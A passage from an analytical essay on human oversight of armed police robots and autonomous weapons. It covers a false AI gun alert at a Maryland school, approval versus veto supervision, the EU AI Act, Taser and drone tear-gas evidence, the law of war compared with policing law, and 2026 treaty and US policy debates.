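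One of those other staff, the principal, reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation. The officer called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first police arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. They drew their guns on Allen, searched him and found no weapon. ABC 17 News reports that Allen told a local television station his first thought was "Was I about to die?" WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes the officers at the scene doubting the alert after they had already pointed their guns at him.

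Maryland's Inspector General for Education worked out how the principal had missed the text message cancelling the alert. The alert had come as an earlier text with a link to a video, which the principal opened and paused to enlarge the image of Allen's hand. Zooming in on a phone like this could cause someone to overlook the second text, The Banner reports. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

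Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Banner that when something goes badly wrong there are "multiple failure points", and that is true here. The software raised a false alarm, and the police sent armed officers on a second-hand report, although ten people in their own department had received the notification and somebody might have checked it. But reviewers exist to catch false alarms, and they corrected this one within two minutes. The cancellation was the step that failed, because it ended the official process without reaching a person who had the alert, a phone and a direct line to the police.

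The principal was trying to protect the school, and enlarging the picture carefully is what a reviewer should do. Lamont Davis, Allen's grandfather, asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The inspector general's finding of no racial bias concerned the software, so it doesn't settle his question.

If the precinct had sent a robot instead of officers, it would have received the description of an armed person but not the cancellation. A supervisor in the control room would have known only that, and might have had no reason to object until Allen moved his hand again.

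### Approving each act or holding a veto

Patriot's two modes, approval and veto, are also the two ways to put a person in charge of a police machine.

A veto is faster than approval only when the supervisor is slow to respond, which weakens the usual argument that it saves time. A robot with a four-second veto window waits four seconds even when an attack is obvious, while a supervisor who has to approve might do so in two. If she takes longer than four seconds, it is mostly because she is unsure or isn't looking, and that is when a machine should be slowest to act. Shortening the window to half a second would make the machine fast but leave nobody a real chance to object. Where half a second matters, as with a knife already at someone's throat, the choice is really between approval and full autonomy.

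If a supervisor can only veto a machine's actions, losing the radio link makes the machine fully autonomous. Makers could prevent this by programming it to use no force without a live link, which would remove the worst difference between this design and one that requires the supervisor's approval. But anyone with a jammer could then disarm the robot, and its owners will be tempted to relax the rule after the first time this happens. A slow link is harder to notice than a dead one, so the supervisor may be looking at a picture from three seconds ago without realizing it.

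Workload matters even more, because the point of autonomy is to let one person look after many machines. Roboticists estimate how many by comparing the time a robot can run unattended with the time it then needs:

robots per person ≈ 1 + (time unattended ÷ time needed)

Suppose each robot raises one alarm an hour, and each alarm takes the supervisor half a minute, including the call to an officer. The formula then gives a limit of about 120 robots per supervisor, but it assumes that alarms never overlap, and they do because they come at random. With only 20 robots, the supervisor is busy for 10 minutes of each hour, so one alarm in six arrives while she is dealing with another. About one in seven waits longer than four seconds before she looks at it.

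If the robots need her approval, those alarms wait a few more seconds, usually less than half a minute, and no robot uses force in the meantime. If she instead has four seconds to veto, the robots act on those alarms without any review. In the stadium, letting one alarm in seven through without review would raise the number of wrongful uses of force from 5 to about 11. Alarms also don't come at random. A loud bang will set off many robots at once, and almost none of them will then have a supervisor.

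If a machine needs approval to use force, a tired or absent supervisor stops it from helping anyone. In the knife attack, a victim may bleed while an alarm waits in a queue. But for most of the people police robots would meet, a half-minute delay would do little harm. It would be sensible to require one person's approval to start any force and to let anyone involved stop it.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

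Once the duties for "high-risk" systems apply, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require makers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 will require whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

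Those duties match four of the five conditions of control fairly well, but Article 14 never mentions the fifth, which is time. A lawyer could argue that a four-second veto still violates the article because nobody can correctly interpret an output that quickly. That is a good argument, but an explicit minimum time would be safer. Green's criticism also applies, since telling a supervisor to stay aware of automation bias doesn't enable her to resist it.

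Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If the two judge independently, this reduces wrongful uses of force in the stadium from 5 to 0.5. But the EU or a member state can exempt the police by law if it considers the two-person rule disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where mistakes lead to force.

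The Act does not list using force on people as a high-risk use, so whether Article 14 covers a system that uses force depends on what else the system does.

- A police robot that looks for wanted people by their faces is on the list, as remote biometric identification. (A separate article bans police from doing this live in public places, with narrow exceptions.)
- A robot that fires a net at whoever raises a knife identifies nobody, and none of the listed police uses clearly describes it.
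- The substation robot might be covered, because the list includes safety components of the electricity supply, and the Act's preamble counts systems that protect the physical integrity of such infrastructure.
- A system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes is outside the Act altogether.

A robot can also be classed as high-risk through product-safety law, but the EU's machinery rules exclude weapons and machines specially built for the police. The gentlest of the four robots may therefore face stricter oversight rules than the one with the net. The drafters were mainly thinking of software that scores, sorts and identifies people, though courts might still stretch the categories to cover a robot. A legislature that wants human oversight of force would do better to mention force explicitly in the law.

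### Measures with evidence behind them

The best-supported measure is to make supervisors form their own judgment before they accept the machine's. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs promote critical engagement and independent checking. Green discusses a version called forcing functions, which hold back the machine's answer or make the user decide first. In experiments these have reduced over-reliance, although people tend to dislike them. The supervisor at the railway station would see the man in the grey coat without the machine's box or the word "knife", and would enter what the man is holding. This would take longer than four seconds, so it suits a machine that waits for approval much better than one that acts unless the supervisor vetoes it.

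Explaining the machine's reasoning is a less reliable fix. According to the same review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Supervisors should also know how well the machine has done in tests. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when it was still in training. The comparison group from the general public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both conditions, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. So the information seems to help people who have learned how to use it.

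Training helps if it includes the machine's failures. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootings to its Patriot courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that crews still make the same kind of mistakes when tests of new Patriot software depart from the script. He thinks the courses are still too short, and that the Army moves people to other jobs before they become really good at this one. In Baltimore County, the inspector general couldn't confirm that staff had attended the original training, because investigators received no attendance records.

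Planted false alarms might keep supervisors alert between real ones, though the evidence is indirect. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners attentive. A police department could do the same with recorded scenes, as long as no live robot can act on them.

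Kenwood High School is the only case to learn from on cancelled alerts. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same display, and training twice a year. A stronger measure would be to replace the original alert with the cancellation on every device, so that nobody could open the picture without learning that reviewers had rejected it. This would be easy to test. Staff could send a false alert one evening, cancel it two minutes later, and count how many people still call for help.

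Green would require an agency to show, with evidence of this kind, that its form of oversight works in practice before it uses the machine. The agency would then also need approval through a public, democratic process. A police department, for example, could test its robot's supervisors with fifty staged false alarms at the end of a long shift, using the real time limit and number of screens, and tell the city council how many they failed to catch.

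## Does distance lead to more force or less?

A supervisor who catches all of the machine's mistakes may still order too much force herself. She is in a control room, where the man on the platform can't hurt her. People have argued about the effects of that safety since armed drones appeared in the early 2000s. Supporters of remote force expect officers to wait, talk and hold fire. Opponents expect them to use force sooner and more often because they risk nothing, especially against someone they see only on a screen.

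Both could be right, and *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) sets out a simple model that helps explain why. In the model, an officer picks the option with the lowest expected combined burden of time, risk of injury on either side and risk of punishment for excessive force. A new weapon between fists and a gun may replace the gun, but it may also replace talking, which is slow. Critics of Tasers call the replacement of talking "lazy cop syndrome".

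Moving the officer to a control room removes the officer's own risk, whether the officer uses force or waits. If the man has a knife, waiting would be dangerous for an officer at the scene, so distance makes it much easier to be patient. If he is just refusing to leave a car park, waiting was already safe, and distance doesn't make it any faster. It does make force easier to use, because he can't fight back. If the model is right, distance should reduce force against dangerous people and increase it against people who are merely in the way.

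An operator who waits also has to end the standoff eventually, and Heyns noted in his 2014 report to the United Nations that unmanned systems generally don't allow for capture. An officer who has talked a man into dropping a knife can handcuff him. A drone can keep hovering or use force, but somebody still has to make the arrest in person.

### When no officer is in danger

Like Sinclair's robot, an operator in another building can't claim self-defence, so only danger to someone else can justify the force. The ACLU describes the American legal test for lethal force as whether the person posed an imminent threat to others and whether force was a reasonable last resort.

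Defense of others includes defense of officers near the suspect, so a remote operator can often justify force by pointing to colleagues in danger, as the police did in Dallas. That justification weakens if those colleagues can safely move back. Under the duty of precaution, a department shouldn't leave officers needlessly close to a suspect and then cite their danger as the reason to gas him by robot.

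Suppose a man attacks a patrol robot with a hammer on an empty street. Police may use the modest force needed to arrest him for damaging property, but they may not kill him to save the robot. In a 2014 review of the laws of 146 countries, Heyns listed permission to use lethal force in defence of property among the provisions that concerned him. A less-lethal weapon would be easier to justify, but a Taser shock can still kill or cause a bad fall. The robot can be repaired, so the operator should usually drive it away.

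The exceptions depend on danger to people, not on the robot's price. For example, the man might be about to seize a weapon from the robot, or the robot might be blocking a gunman's way to a classroom.

In war, too, people seem to value a machine much less than a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) found that national-security professionals playing through a crisis escalated less when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. Distance can therefore make people more willing to send a machine into danger and less willing to retaliate when they lose it.

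### Tasers in Chicago

The most detailed figures on how officers use a weapon that is safer for them come from Tasers, which reach only about nine metres. Until March 2010, Chicago's police mostly limited Tasers to sergeants and field training officers. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. Ba and Grogger analysed 36,112 use-of-force reports from 2005 to 2015. They compared the change among patrol officers with the change among sergeants, who had carried Tasers all along, to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a rise in crime.

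| Uses of force per 100 officers per month | January 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Patrol officers, Tasers | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, firearms | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

("Sergeants" includes field training officers.)

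In the first two and a half years, patrol officers' use of force rose by 0.53 and sergeants' by 0.25. The difference of 0.28 is a little over 10 percent of the patrol officers' original rate, but it was only marginally significant, so it could be chance. In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and retrained its officers. By then the manufacturer had added health risks and officers' personal liability to its courses. Ba and Grogger estimate that after these changes, having Tasers reduced patrol officers' total use of force by 14 percent.

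The estimated 14 percent fall is uncertain. Patrol officers' own rate only returned to about its original level, and the estimate shows a fall because the sergeants' rate kept rising. The estimate is right only if patrol officers would otherwise have followed the same trend. The two groups had moved roughly in parallel before 2010, which supports this assumption, but the sergeants also went through the retraining and may have reacted differently. A more cautious reading is that the new weapon may have increased force at first and that the increase didn't last.

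Tasers didn't measurably reduce shootings, and Ba and Grogger (2019) reached the same conclusion in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*. But shootings were so rare that the earlier paper's figures can't rule out a large reduction. Ba and Grogger also cite a training exercise in which 17 of 32 officers without Tasers used their guns against a potentially lethal attacker, compared with 7 of 32 officers with Tasers. This supports the hope that officers will use a milder option instead of a gun, though officers in an exercise know that nobody will die.

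The injury figures are more worrying, because they suggest that remote force protects officers more than suspects. Officers were hurt in 16.5 percent of incidents involving Tasers and in 53.6 percent of those involving major force, such as punches and batons. Suspects were hurt in 36.9 and 41.0 percent. These were different kinds of encounter, so the weapon doesn't explain the whole gap. But after patrol officers got Tasers, injuries per incident fell only for the police. A remote-controlled robot could protect officers even better without making the force any safer for the person it hits.

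The Chicago results apply only partly to robots. An officer with a Taser still stands near the suspect, sees his face and may get hurt, so the study tests the effect of a weapon that is easy to use rather than the effect of distance. It is most relevant to robots with gel or shock weapons, which police may regard as low-stakes.

### More force without firing

In London, the presence of Tasers seems to have led police to use force more often. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, ran a randomized trial with the City of London Police, who cover the capital's financial district. Over a year, 400 shifts included an officer with a Taser and 400 didn't. Officers carrying Tasers used force 48 percent more often than officers on the Taser-free shifts, and their colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts used it 19 percent more often.

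Officers fired the Tasers only twice during the year, according to the University of Cambridge, so the shocks explain almost none of the increase. Ariel thinks the sight of the weapon made suspects more aggressive and that officers responded. Complaints fell from nine to five, which he takes as a sign that the police weren't starting the trouble. Assaults on officers rose from three to six, but with so few assaults, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The Police Federation of England and Wales objects in *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* that the police force studied is unusual and small, with fewer than 700 officers.

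Alternatively, officers with a Taser nearby may have felt safer and intervened sooner. The trial can't separate this from Ariel's explanation. If Ariel is right that suspects react to a visible weapon, hiding the robot's launcher might reduce the use of force, much as Ariel suggests hiding Tasers. If instead officers become bolder when they feel safe, hiding it won't help, and operators in a control room might be bolder still.

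### The person on the screen

Unlike the two Taser studies, some laboratory experiments have put the person using force out of the other person's reach. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give another man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. About 65 percent continued to the strongest shock when the man was in another room, 40 percent when he was in the same room, and 30 percent when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate.

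But when the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers obeyed to the end. A police operator in a control room is far from the suspect and may have a commander standing next to her, which would combine the two conditions under which the volunteers obeyed most.

Milgram was testing obedience, though, and an operator may have to decide for herself. She also sees the suspect up close on video, whereas Milgram's volunteers couldn't see the man in the next room. In a 2017 experiment by Abraham Rutchick and colleagues that included a video link, participants operated a machine they believed was killing ladybugs, and they tried to kill more when they operated it remotely. Killing an insect is very different from shocking a person, so a police academy could run a better test by giving officers the same role-play through a doorway and through a robot's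 camera, and counting how often they use force.

### Did armed drones make states readier to strike?

Philip Alston, who preceded Heyns as UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2010 that drone crews working entirely through screens might develop a "Playstation" mentality. He was more worried about commanders and politicians, whom he expected to interpret the legal limits on killing too loosely because drones let a state kill without risking its own forces. In 2013 Heyns added that a government that loses no soldiers faces less opposition at home, especially if it can keep the details of its strikes secret. Alston's report and its successors appear in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

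The American record fits this argument but doesn't prove it. A drone missile killed six men in a car in Yemen in November 2002. By February 2014, drones had killed at least 2,835 people in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, according to an estimate Heyns cites. It is hard to imagine the United States sending soldiers or crewed bombers into those countries as often. But the drones arrived at the same time as a campaign against al-Qaeda, so the numbers don't show what the government would have done without drones.

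Drone strikes in Pakistan fell from more than a hundred in 2010 to a handful in 2016, although the drones were as safe for their crews as before. So crew safety alone can't determine how often a state strikes; targets, politics and rules also matter.

The argument about public opinion is weaker for police, because a police chief doesn't have to persuade voters to accept soldiers' deaths before sending officers to a protest. Alston's point about stretching the rules applies better, because a chief who no longer risks any officers may start to describe more situations as emergencies.

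### What police drones can show

Unarmed drones offer some support for the idea that distance makes police more patient. Police in Chula Vista describe a case in which a caller reported a man with a gun, but the drone's operator saw that it was a cigarette lighter and told the officers before they arrived. An officer on foot would have had to get much closer to see this.

That is a single story from the department that runs the program. A useful study would compare how often officers use force at similar calls with and without a drone, but no such figures seem to have been published. A department with too few drones for every call could send them to a random half of calls and count how often officers use force in each group. Because these drones are unarmed, the result would show only whether a better view calms officers, not whether remote operators would be tempted to use a weapon.

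### Tear gas from the air

Israel is the best-documented case of a state gaining the ability to drop tear gas on crowds from the air. In spring 2018, Palestinians in Gaza began weekly demonstrations near the fence with Israel to demand an end to the blockade and the return of refugees. On 30 March, a drone dropped about ten gas canisters from a height of 10 to 20 metres, according to CTech's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters*.

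Israeli officials gave safety and reach as reasons for the drones. Winer's *Israel to Deploy Tear Gas Drones Against Gaza Border Protests* quotes Yaakov Shabtai, deputy commander of the Border Police, as saying that the equipment removed any danger to the troops and "enables reaching places that until now we couldn't get to". Bellingcat's *First ISIS, then Iraq, now Israel* (2018) identifies the most common model as a commercial drone with two pods of six grenades each. It could fly up to several kilometres, whereas Israel's longest-range gas grenade reached several hundred metres and couldn't be fired in large volleys.

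The army told Janes that using this extra range to disperse people earlier would keep them from reaching the fence, and that a crowd a few metres from it was much more dangerous. Since soldiers were shooting people near the fence, keeping a crowd away might have saved lives. But it also meant using force on people before they threatened anybody, which the rule of necessity rarely allows.

Some of the gas reached people who weren't protesting. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights' *The Gaza Strip and Israel* describes a foreign correspondent's account of a drone dropping gas on a communal tent about 500 metres inside Gaza, where women and children had gathered. A UN commission of inquiry found that another drone had gassed a clearly marked field hospital. Bellingcat thought the army also appeared to be deliberately targeting journalists and activists who were away from the front line.

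The drones did not end the shooting. *The UN Independent Commission of Inquiry on the 2018 Gaza protests* counted 189 Palestinians killed at the demonstrations by the end of 2018, 183 of them by Israeli live fire. Live fire injured another 6,106. Four Israeli soldiers were injured. DroneDJ's *Again the Israeli Army uses drones to disperse tear gas* (2018) reports that the largest use of gas drones up to then came on 14 May, which was also the deadliest day of the conflict since 2014. The gas was used alongside heavy gunfire, though soldiers might have shot even more people without the drones. There is no comparable case to test this against.

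In its detailed findings on Gaza, published by the UN Human Rights Council, the commission concluded that the rules of war applied to fighters but policing rules applied to civilians, even violent ones. For most of the crowd, then, the question was whether this much force was necessary, as it is in policing.

The army later introduced a gas drone in the West Bank that flies at about 300 feet. One of the project's leaders, identified only as Major A., told Israel National News that "no stone will reach this height". At that height, a stone-thrower endangers neither the operator nor the drone, so using gas requires another justification, such as danger to soldiers or civilians below.

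In January 2022, Israeli police used drones to gas Israeli citizens for the first time, at a protest by Bedouin in the Negev desert. In April and May, police used the drones during riots at the Al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem, and photographs show women, children and elderly people running from the falling canisters. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights say that the police had "imported" the weapon from the occupied territories. Israeli forces had used it at the Gaza fence four years before the Negev protest.

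Police in the Indian state of Haryana took up the method in February 2024, when they dropped tear gas from drones on farmers at the Shambhu crossing. The farmers were travelling from neighbouring Punjab to Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. Officials in Punjab objected that the drones had entered their state. Some farmers flew kites to tangle the propellers, so the question of protecting a machine has at least come up in practice. A kite string can bring down a drone, and the falling drone can hurt people underneath, but the police can remove both dangers by flying it away.

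More recent evidence is mostly about purchases. Israel's police have decided to buy See-Shoot, a remote-controlled gun the army has used since 2008, according to Ynet's *'See-Shoot' firing system on the way to Israel Police*. The stated purpose is to deal with drone smuggling at the borders, but officials were also considering using it against Palestinians who cross the security fence near Jerusalem. If they approve this, police will also aim the gun at people whose crossing doesn't by itself threaten anyone's life.

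### Heyns on protest

Heyns predicted in 2013 that some states would want armed drones for crowd control. In April 2014 he criticized laws that let police break up an assembly by force simply because people haven't obeyed an order to leave. Such laws focus on restoring order, regardless of whether anybody in the crowd is dangerous. One law he found allowed police to use lethal weapons against demonstrators who tried to pass a police barrier. Drones let police enforce such laws without getting close to the crowd.

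He also warned that the way police manage a protest can increase violence on all sides. The UN commission describes something like this in Gaza. After the killings of 14 May, fewer families came, and groups of young people increasingly used slingshots and burning kites. The protesters and Israel each said they were responding to the other's force. Live fire probably did far more than gas to cause this change, but the example shows that a crowd's behaviour can depend on what the police have already done to it.

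In his later 2014 report, Heyns asked whether unmanned systems should count as lawful police weapons, even when they carry less-lethal weapons. He wanted the UN's human rights chief to convene experts on the question. In 2016 he warned of a "clear protection gap" if the Human Rights Council ignored such weapons in policing, because the other UN bodies that discuss them don't have the same role outside war.

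## How the debate compares with that on autonomous weapons

Heyns worried about a protection gap because diplomats discuss autonomous weapons almost entirely as weapons of war. An autonomous weapon is one that selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data after someone has activated it. The net-firing robot dog from Lianyungang would fit that definition, as would an armed drone over a battlefield. Governments have argued about autonomous weapons for the battlefield for more than a decade and have produced draft definitions, limits and bans that lawmakers could copy for the police. But those drafts assume the law of war, which allows soldiers to do many things that police may not.

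### One armed man under two sets of rules

Under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, soldiers may attack enemy fighters and military objects but not civilians. An enemy soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the other side, until he surrenders, is captured or is too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality in war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The enemy soldier's death doesn't count as part of that harm.

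Human rights law, which governs policing, does count harm to the suspect. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) lists the purposes for which officials may take life: defending someone from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape, and putting down a riot or insurrection. Even then, they may use no more force than is absolutely necessary. According to Human Rights Watch, a police killing must be necessary and proportionate, and also a last resort to protect life.

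Suppose a man is asleep on a bench at a small railway station with a rifle across his knees, while a cleaner sweeps the platform four metres away. In one case he is a uniformed enemy soldier in wartime, and in the other the country is at peace and a passenger has called the police.

| What the man does | Enemy soldier in war | Armed man in peacetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sleeps | Soldiers may shoot him without warning | Police may take the rifle and arrest him, but not shoot |
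| Wakes and runs away with the rifle | Soldiers may shoot him | Police may chase him, and may shoot only if he is a grave danger and nothing milder would do |
| Aims at the cleaner | Soldiers may shoot him | Police may shoot him, after a warning if there is time |
| Puts the rifle down and raises his hands | Soldiers must accept his surrender | Police may use only the force they need to arrest him |

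In war, the first three rows have the same answer, so a machine that reliably recognized enemy uniforms and surrender would get the whole column right. Every row has a different answer in policing, so the machine would have to track what the man is doing from second to second.

The cleaner's position also differs between war and policing. Suppose the only weapon within reach is a small missile that would probably kill her as well as the sleeping man. A commander in war may fire it if her death wouldn't be excessive compared with the military advantage. Her death would surely be excessive if the man were a private, but perhaps not if he were the general directing an offensive. Police sometimes have to risk hurting a bystander to save other people, but they have no military advantage to weigh against her life, and no reason to endanger her while the man sleeps.

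A soldier's task differs most from a police officer's in a war between two uniformed armies. The tasks become much more alike when fighters dress like everyone else. Soldiers then often have to judge people by their conduct, because civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

The law also depends on the situation, not on who owns the machine. An occupying army does a lot of police work at checkpoints, and the rules for combat and for policing can both apply to one crowd, as at the Gaza fence. If an army bought a robot for the front and later posted it at a checkpoint, different rules would apply, and someone would have to recognize the change.

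### Why police may use tear gas and armies may not

Police rules are in some ways looser than military ones. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, governments promise not to use riot control agents, such as tear gas, "as a method of warfare", but their police may use them for law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

One reason tear gas is banned in war but allowed in policing is the risk of escalation. Soldiers who smell gas can't tell at once what it is, and if they assume the worst, they may retaliate with deadly chemical weapons. Armies in the First World War used tear gas before they used chlorine. Police use of tear gas doesn't carry the same risk because demonstrators have no chemical weapons to retaliate with.

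Another reason is how armies use the gas. In Vietnam, American forces used it to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers into the open, where soldiers could shoot them. Gas used this way contributes to killing even if it does little harm by itself. Police are supposed to use gas so that they don't have to shoot. This justification no longer holds when forces use both gas and gunfire, as Israeli forces did at the Gaza fence on 14 May 2018.

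A complete ban on gas in battle is also easier to enforce than a list of acceptable gases, though it is not always obeyed. In November 2024 the treaty's inspectors reported finding CS, a common tear gas, in samples from a Ukrainian trench.

Expanding bullets are a similar case. An 1899 Hague declaration banned them in war because of the wounds they cause, but many police forces use them because a bullet that flattens inside its target is less likely to pass through and hit someone else.

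A ban on autonomous weapons in war wouldn't automatically stop the police from using them. Tear gas is an awkward precedent for people who want a ban in both settings. Governments could give it up in war more easily because they kept it for policing, and they might try to make the same bargain over autonomous weapons.

### Is autonomy harder to justify in policing?

Heyns thought his objections to autonomous weapons, which concern dignity and responsibility, apply with more force in policing, where the law demands a judgment about each person. Amnesty International's *Autonomous weapons systems in law enforcement*, sent to the UN Secretary-General in response to a 2023 General Assembly resolution, describes the problems of using such weapons in policing as "intractable" and says that much of the debate has been about armies.

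Human Rights Watch makes the most detailed case, arguing that software which finds a weapon in a video may still misjudge the danger because it doesn't combine what it detects with tone of voice and facial expression. The robot's presence may also change the behavior it is measuring. Few people know how to behave in front of an armed robot, so a woman who would stay calm with an officer may back away or freeze, and the robot may classify her fear as a threat. This is a good argument because a better camera wouldn't remove the problem. Researchers could test it by comparing how volunteers move when they meet an officer and when they meet a robot in the same corridor.

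Human Rights Watch also argues that a machine can't talk to people well enough to calm them down, so it can't make force a last resort. This argument seemed stronger a few years ago, before software could hold a long and fluent conversation. It is still unclear whether a frightened man with a knife would listen to a machine, and Human Rights Watch is right that nobody should assume he would.

Its argument about protest depends less on how well the technology works. Police may use force to disperse people only in exceptional circumstances, and a machine would have to tell violent protesters from peaceful ones. Even a machine that did this perfectly could scare people away from a lawful demonstration, especially in a country where they don't trust the government that programmed it. But a remote-controlled gas drone could scare them just as much, so this is partly an argument against robots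 in general.

Human Rights Watch also expects that developers would need mass surveillance to train and test these weapons, and that this would violate the right to privacy. It seems developers could avoid this by staging scenes with actors, although such scenes have the weaknesses already described.

It cites the UN Human Rights Committee, which in 2019 recommended against developing or using autonomous weapons "either in times of war or in times of peace" unless their use conforms with the right to life. The committee thus left open that some weapon might meet this condition. Saxon goes further and accepts that autonomous weapons may come to meet the requirements of human rights law. He still objects to their regular use in policing, on grounds of dignity and the freedoms of thought and expression, and prefers what he calls a co-active design.

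One could reply that policing is an easier setting for autonomy than war. The stakes are usually lower, the force is milder, and the police know the place. A weapon on a battlefield faces an enemy who studies it and adapts, whereas nobody jams the substation robot's radio or sends decoys to confuse it. The robot can also repeat a warning, back away and wait for a guard, and its owners can test it at the gate where it will work.

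Part of the objection doesn't hold for milder force. The last-resort test concerns killing, so much of what Human Rights Watch writes about it doesn't apply to a gentle push. But the necessity test and the problem of bystanders still apply.

The lower stakes in policing are a weaker reason to let a machine use force without human approval than they seem, because waiting for an officer is usually also low-risk in situations where a wrongful push would do little harm. Missile crews have a much better reason than the police to let a machine act fast.

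The point about familiar surroundings is true of a fenced site but mostly false of a protest or a stranger's flat. Some military settings are also much simpler than a street. Human Rights Watch cites the American Phalanx gun system and Israel's Iron Dome, which it describes as missile defences, as existing weapons with some autonomy. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over open water puts hardly any civilians at risk and never has to select a person as a target.

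Armies therefore have many uses for autonomous weapons that don't involve targeting people. Police have very few, apart from bringing down drones, because they nearly always use force to stop or move a person. This makes autonomy harder to justify for most of the uses police would want. The reply succeeds mainly where the machine does little more than block someone's way, as a locked gate would.

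### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

Many governments and campaigners want to ban the worst autonomous weapons and limit the others. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for a treaty along these lines. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans.

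The treaty would ban any weapon whose operator can't predict the outcome of its use of force, and any weapon that deliberately targets a human being, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). A very accurate machine gun that picked out enemy soldiers would be illegal only under the second ban.

The ICRC has practical as well as moral reasons for the second ban. In a working paper for the talks, it warns of the danger to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering (ICRC, 2026).

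For the weapons that remain, the ICRC wants several limits. One, proposed in the summary published with its paper (ICRC, 2026), would restrict their targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. A school becomes a military objective only if an army uses it, for instance as a barracks, and loses that status when the soldiers leave. A machine that can recognize a tank by its shape can't determine from a school's shape whether soldiers are using it.

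Human Rights Watch proposes similar bans and a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. For all other autonomous weapons, operators would have to understand the weapon and be able to intervene, the weapon would have to be predictable, and users would have to limit where, for how long and against what it operates. Human Rights Watch counted at least 129 countries in favour of negotiating a treaty that includes both bans and regulations.

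It chose the words "use of force" so that the duty would cover policing as well as war. If the ban on targeting people also covered policing, it would stop the Lianyungang robot dog from firing its net on its own, however well the robot recognized a knife. The ban would not apply to the turret in Hebron if a soldier really does choose each target. The substation robot is harder to classify because it selects a person and pushes him, but few people would call a slow, padded barrier a weapon.

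### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The United States has not accepted a ban on autonomous weapons. Its policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

The word "appropriate" lets the amount of judgment vary. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile might decide only when to switch on the defences, while an officer planning an attack on a village might approve every target. This flexibility makes sense, but without a definition it is hard to prove that any level was too low. The Patriot crews of 2003 worked under a requirement for "positive human control" that had the same weakness.

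The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that protect bases and ships from fast attacks, but only if they target objects rather than people. So even American policy treats targeting people as more serious, without forbidding it.

Congress took up the subject in 2026, partly out of unease at the administration's plans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, Liang reports, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In June, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

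The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would put the "appropriate levels" standard into law and give it more content:

- People must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and end its operation.
- A fail-safe must let them take manual control.
- The weapon must give its controllers adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets.
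- Testers must check it in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.
- The department must keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Most of this text came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons. On 5 June, the equivalent House committee approved a shorter version, which would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and leave it more discretion. Both committees had finished by midsummer, but Congress hadn't passed the rules, and Liang considered their prospects uncertain.

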